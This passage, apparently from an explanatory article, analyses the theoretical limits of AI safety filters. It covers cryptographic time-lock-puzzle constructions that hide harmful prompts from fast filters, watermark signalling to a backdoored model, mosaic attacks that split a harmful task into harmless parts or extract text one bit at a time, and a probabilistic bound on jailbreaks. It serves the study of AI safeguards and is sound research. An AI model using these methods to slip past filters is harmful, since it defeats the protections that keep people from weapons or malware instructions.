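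These guarantees depend on the corrections being right. A false report that leads the company to label an acceptable prompt as harmful can make the Halving algorithm discard the perfect rule, and attackers could submit such reports deliberately. The regret algorithm tolerates some wrong labels, but its guarantee is then relative to those labels. A change of policy causes the same problem, because the previously perfect rule may now be wrong.

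The company can reduce misses by biasing the vote, so that the filter passes a prompt only if the rules calling it harmful hold less than 1% of the remaining weight. Each miss then leaves less than 1% of the weight, so a 200-bit rule set allows at most 30 misses. A false alarm may eliminate only 1% of the weight, so there could be up to 13,793 of them. That may be a good tradeoff for a malware filter, but even a few misses are too many for a filter against biological weapons, because one of them could be a complete set of instructions for making one.

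## Are there harmful inputs that no efficient filter can detect?

Some models have harmful inputs that no efficient filter can detect, if standard assumptions in cryptography hold. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) construct language models that obey harmful prompts disguised so that no sufficiently fast filter can tell them from harmless ones. More labelled prompts wouldn't help such a filter, because it lacks the computing time to apply the right rule.

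### When two kinds of prompt look the same

Suppose one program, $G$, writes harmless prompts and another, $G'$, writes disguised harmful ones. The advantage of a filter $F$ is the difference between how often it blocks each kind:

$$\mathrm{adv}(F) = \left|\Pr_{z \sim G'}[F(z)=1] - \Pr_{z \sim G}[F(z)=1]\right|.$$

If every filter in some group has only a tiny advantage, harmless prompts and disguised harmful ones are computationally indistinguishable for that group. A filter with an advantage of 0.1% that blocks 1% of the harmless prompts blocks at most 1.1% of the disguised ones. To catch 99% of the disguised prompts, it would have to block at least 98.9% of the harmless ones.

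The total variation distance between $G$ and $G'$ is the largest advantage any filter could have in distinguishing them with unlimited computing time. In this construction the distance is close to 1, so a filter with enough time could distinguish the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly, but no efficient filter can detect the difference.

### A puzzle that takes too long for the filter

The construction relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. In Rivest, Shamir and Wagner's 1996 version, the solver has to square a number $t$ times in a row, each time keeping only the remainder after division by $n$, the product of two secret primes. Extra processors don't help, because each squaring needs the result of the last one. The puzzle's creator knows the primes and can use them to take a shortcut, which needs only a few thousand steps when $n$ has 2,048 bits, even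 if $t$ is a billion. Nobody has proved that people who don't know the primes can't find a shortcut too, but decades of experience support the assumption that they can't.

The theorem starts from any model $M$ and any program $G$ whose harmless prompts are varied enough. There is then a modified model $M'$, and a program $G'$ about as fast as $G$, such that:

- $M'$ responds to a disguised prompt almost exactly as $M$ would respond to the harmful request hidden in it.
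- $M'$ behaves like $M$ on nearly all prompts from $G$.
- No filter whose running time is much shorter than $t^{\varepsilon}$ has more than a small advantage. Here $\varepsilon$ is a constant between 0 and 1 that the theorem doesn't specify.

The puzzle looks like random noise to a fast filter, so an attacker can hide it in the apparently random word choices of an ordinary text. $M'$ runs long enough to solve the puzzle. The attacker needs no secret arrangement with whoever built the model.

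The harmless prompts have to be varied enough to encode a puzzle. If a company accepts only 1,000 approved prompts, a puzzle can't be hidden in any of them. The puzzle contains two numbers about the size of $n$. If each number is 2,048 bits long, the text would need at least 1,000 words to hold both at about 4 bits per word, the rate for the 30-word hate-speech prompt.

Two variants drop the condition that the filter is faster than the model. In one, the attacker and $M'$ share a secret key, and in the other, $M'$ has a public key that anyone can use. In both, no polynomial-time filter (the usual definition of "efficient" in theoretical computer science) can detect the disguised prompts, even one that takes longer than the model. But somebody must have built the key into the model, and the filter must be unable to read it there.

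### The right rule is short but slow

Some program does label all these prompts correctly. It solves any puzzle hidden in the text and checks whether a harmful request comes out. This program is short, so its complexity term in the Occam bound would be small, but description length doesn't count running time. The problem is therefore realisable for the class of all programs and unrealisable for the class of fast filters. If half the prompts come from $G$ and half from $G'$, the error rate of a filter $F$ is

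$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\text{false-alarm rate} + \text{miss rate}) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \mathrm{adv}(F)\right),$$

which is close to 50% for every fast filter, short or long.

A certificate computed on prompts from $G$ does not reveal this, because even a filter that passes every prompt classifies almost all prompts from $G$ correctly.

The strongest abstention guarantees and the mistake bound of $k$ assume that the class contains a perfect rule, so they don't apply to a fast filter here. Abstaining doesn't help, since the filter would abstain on harmless and disguised prompts at almost the same rate. A vote that included slow rules could identify the right rule, but it would take too long to run.

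### Filters that check answers or edit prompts

Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem for filters that read both the prompt and the answer, and it holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. For any model with varied outputs and any measure of harm, there exist a modified model and a modified measure with two properties. The modified model's answers are harmful by the modified measure, and no efficient filter can tell them from the original model's answers.

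The theorem changes the definition of harm as well as the model. The new definition agrees with the old one on almost all of the original model's ordinary outputs, but it also counts an answer as harmful if solving a puzzle hidden in it reveals something harmful. In the main version, this puzzle takes exponential time, so no user could solve it either. An easier puzzle would let a patient user extract the content, but it would also reduce the time a filter needs to do so.

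Ball and colleagues concede that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. They have in mind harm that is harder to recognise, such as a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. The theorem about outputs therefore doesn't show that a filter must miss plain instructions for making a weapon. Nor does the theorem about prompts, because once $M'$ has unlocked a harmful request, it answers as $M$ would, and a filter that reads the answer may catch it.

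A third theorem covers filters that edit a prompt before passing it on. It uses watermarks, which are hidden patterns that let a model's developer recognise text the model has written. If some watermark survives every edit the filter may make, an attacker can use it to signal secretly to a model built to respond to that watermark. An efficient filter must either reject the prompt or pass on a version that still works. The formal proof requires the attacker and the model to share a key, a condition missing from the informal statement.

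SmoothLLM's random character changes are edits of this kind, but they don't fit the formal definition, under which any series of permitted edits is also permitted. A filter that may change one character could therefore change all of them, which would remove any watermark. The proof doesn't seem to need this condition, so the theorem would probably extend to a limited number of changes.

### Judging text by its meaning

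In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues had already argued that filters can't reliably judge text by its meaning. They begin with programs, since a company may want to block any program that behaves like malware. Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour is permitted. They acknowledge that the theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real ones. The theorem also rules out only filters that are always right. A filter can still block every program it can't verify, though it will also block many harmless ones.

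Their second result holds for texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible transformation to its answer, and that a transformed harmful answer is still harmful if the user can reverse the transformation. Suppose there are four possible answers, of which A and B are acceptable and C and D are harmful. A user may have told the model to write A in place of C. A filter that checks only the answer can't detect this, so it would have to classify A as harmful, and B for the same reason. In general, such a filter can't consistently classify some answers as acceptable and others as harmful.

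This is a worst case, because a user who can match a particular harmful text with a particular harmless one may already have the harmful text. Glukhov and colleagues note that real attackers would need a transformation that doesn't depend on such knowledge. They add that the strict result doesn't apply to filters that see the prompt and answer together, as Anthropic's newer Constitutional Classifiers do.

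### Harmful answers from acceptable parts

A user can also request parts of a harmful answer in separate conversations and assemble them later. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic prompt attack. Their example is ransomware, which encrypts a victim's data and demands payment. Each of its functions can be harmless on its own.

A filter could label every message correctly and still fail to stop an attacker who splits a harmful task into harmless parts. The problem would be realisable, and the filter's error rate would be zero under every distribution, including the attacker's. Needing many answers held the attacker back in Sharma and colleagues' model of a ten-step weapons project, but it doesn't here because the filter correctly passes each part.

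In the extreme case, the model is allowed to give only two different answers. A user who can get the model to encode a forbidden text in bits could still ask for one bit at a time. At 4 bits per word, a 500-word text would take about 2,000 questions. A filter that judges each conversation separately cannot detect the pattern. A company could check an account's whole history instead, but the user could open several accounts.

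Glukhov and colleagues concede that such attacks aren't always practical, because the user has to know which parts to request and how to combine them. For example, a user who gets a model to output every letter of the alphabet learns nothing from the letters without knowing how to order them.

### A model that can still give harmful answers

*Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) studies the model's own output probabilities, without a filter. It splits a prompt into a concept, such as a tutorial on making a cake, and a query, which is the wording around the concept. The attacker can change only the query.

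A PAC-Bayes bound for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text, implies that a model that imitates this text well will also imitate its harmful parts when asked directly. The bound is looser for harmful prompts than for prompts overall, especially if harmful prompts are rare in the text.

Their theorem on jailbreaks assumes that safety training makes harmful answers less likely without eliminating them. For one harmful concept, suppose the model has $n$ possible answers, of which $m$ are harmful. A jailbreak succeeds if it raises the total probability of harmful answers to at least $p$. The attacker can shift the output probabilities by a distance $\varepsilon$ towards that outcome. The probability that the attacker can find a jailbreak is then at least

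$$1 - \gamma_s\left(1 - \Phi\!\left(a + \varepsilon\sqrt{n-1}\right)\right), \qquad a \approx \frac{m - 1 - (n-1)p}{\sqrt{(n-1)\,p\,(1-p)}},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The probability is over models that training might produce, and $\gamma_s$ measures how strongly training concentrates them in the region that is safe even after the attacker's shift. If training spread models evenly over all possible output probabilities, $\gamma_s$ would be 1.

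With 1,001 answers, 100 of them harmful, $p = 10\%$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the formula gives a lower bound of 93% when $\gamma_s = 1$. Once $\gamma_s$ exceeds about 14, the bound falls below zero and is useless. Safety training aims to concentrate models in the safe region, so the theorem's title, "Jailbreak is unavoidable", is too strong. The theorem also assumes that the attacker can shift the probabilities by $\varepsilon$, which is much of what a jailbreak has to achieve.

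Su and colleagues use the analysis to improve safety training. Standard methods penalise a model for moving too far from its earlier version, which preserves some harmful answers. For harmful prompts, Su and colleagues instead compare the model with how the earlier version responds when a safety instruction precedes the prompt. Averaged over direct requests and ten kinds of attack, the success rate fell from 42.0% to 37.0% on one benchmark and from 28.4% to 20.9% on another. The model's helpfulness score fell slightly, from 6.8 to 6.6.

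*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) argues that a system combining training that adjusts output probabilities with an external filter is still subject to the filter's computational limits.

### What each result requires

| Result | Main assumptions | Models covered | What would have to be true of a deployed system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and colleagues, fast prompt filters | Time-lock puzzles exist; harmless prompts are varied | Some model, built for a given source of harmless prompts | The model finds and solves hidden puzzles |
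| Ball and colleagues, all efficient prompt filters | One-way functions or public-key encryption exist | Some model with a built-in key | Someone planted a key that the filter can't read |
| Ball and colleagues, answer filters | Time-lock puzzles exist; the measure of harm may change | Some model | Answers cause harm that no efficient filter can recognise |
| Ball and colleagues, editing filters | A watermark survives the edits | Some model with a shared key | The model responds to the watermark |
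| Glukhov and colleagues, transformed answers | The filter sees only the answer | Every model that can apply any reversible transformation | The user can reverse a transformation unknown to the filter |
| Glukhov and colleagues, mosaic prompts | Acceptable parts combine into something harmful | Every model that supplies the parts | The user can assemble the parts, and the company doesn't connect the requests |
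| Su and colleagues | Harmful answers remain possible; the attacker can shift probabilities by $\varepsilon$ | Most models from a training process, if $\gamma_s$ is small | Someone can estimate $\gamma_s$ and $\varepsilon$, and no filter blocks the answer |

### From some model to a real one

Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way. But they argue that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks, as in 2016, when attackers used one in Ethereum smart contracts to steal more than $60 million. The peer-reviewed version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), adds that an outside body without access to a model's weights needs a filter that works for every model, so one counterexample is enough to rule such a filter out.

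This is a good argument for giving auditors access to the weights. It matters less to a company that filters its own chatbot, since the filter only has to work for that model. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) therefore goes too far in reporting that the results should hold for any filter-based system.

The model in the proof looks for puzzles without instructions to do so. An ordinary chatbot would probably need decoding instructions in the prompt, and a filter can look for those. Ball and colleagues report that simple disguises got more jailbreaks past two public guard models. But a better filter could detect jailbreaks disguised this way, so the experiment doesn't test the theorem.

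Existence results also don't measure how often undetectable prompts occur or how hard they are to find. One such result is a proof that NIST, the US standards agency, recently announced, which extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports the proof's conclusion that for any guardrails, some prompt makes the AI ignore its rules. The conclusion requires some assumption that the system is useful, because no prompt can break a system that refuses everything. The article also notes that the proof gives attackers no method for finding new exploits.

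### Filters with more access or more computing time

The theorems about prompts assume a filter that can't read the model's internal states. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) argues that external guard models miss important information for this reason, and studies how to detect harm from those states. If a model has solved a puzzle and is acting on the hidden request, a filter that reads its activations might detect the request without solving the puzzle itself. The filter has to read them late enough, because until the model has solved the puzzle, the activations may reveal no more than the prompt does.

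The theorems don't cover filters based on a model's internal representations, but that doesn't guarantee that such filters work. Glukhov and colleagues expect it to be hard to prove them reliable, and *False Sense of Security* found that probes of this kind had mostly learned superficial patterns.

The main theorem also doesn't cover a filter with about as much computing time as the model. Ball and colleagues conclude that companies must invest at least as many resources in safety as in capability, which is more than they prove. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.5 and the model took a trillion steps, the theorem would cover filters limited to far fewer than a million steps, but not a filter with a tenth of the model's computing time.

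A powerful filter helps little if a weak one screens its inputs first. Suppose a small external classifier forwards 5.5% of prompts to a larger one and is no more likely to forward disguised prompts than others. Then 94.5% of the disguised prompts never reach the larger classifier. The theorem doesn't cover the first classifier in Anthropic's two-stage design, because that classifier reads the chatbot's activations.

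### Making attacks more expensive

A filter that cannot detect some harmful inputs can still be useful if it makes those inputs hard to find. The final version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers may be an example, since testers achieved only one high-risk breach against it. NIST recommends that organisations look for prompts that break their systems and fix the weaknesses before attackers find them. Such fixes wouldn't help against the model in Ball and colleagues' proof, where $G'$ produces new disguised prompts with little computation and patching one doesn't reveal the next.

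Glukhov and colleagues recommend approaching the problem as one of computer security, using measures such as user monitoring and access control. For example, a company can block a model from using sensitive tools or data once it has read untrusted text. This limits what the model can do even if the filter fails, but it doesn't stop a user from reading a harmful answer.

In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) propose a framework for proving such systems secure. They list what an attacker can do, such as see the model or tamper with its training data, and define security as a game against an attacker with those abilities. They separately require completeness, meaning that the system must work properly when nobody attacks it, which rules out blocking everything. They also prove that designers can split the goal into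 helpfulness and harmlessness and handle each with its own module. But the framework assumes a test of whether a result is harmful, and nobody has a test that is always right for judgements about meaning.
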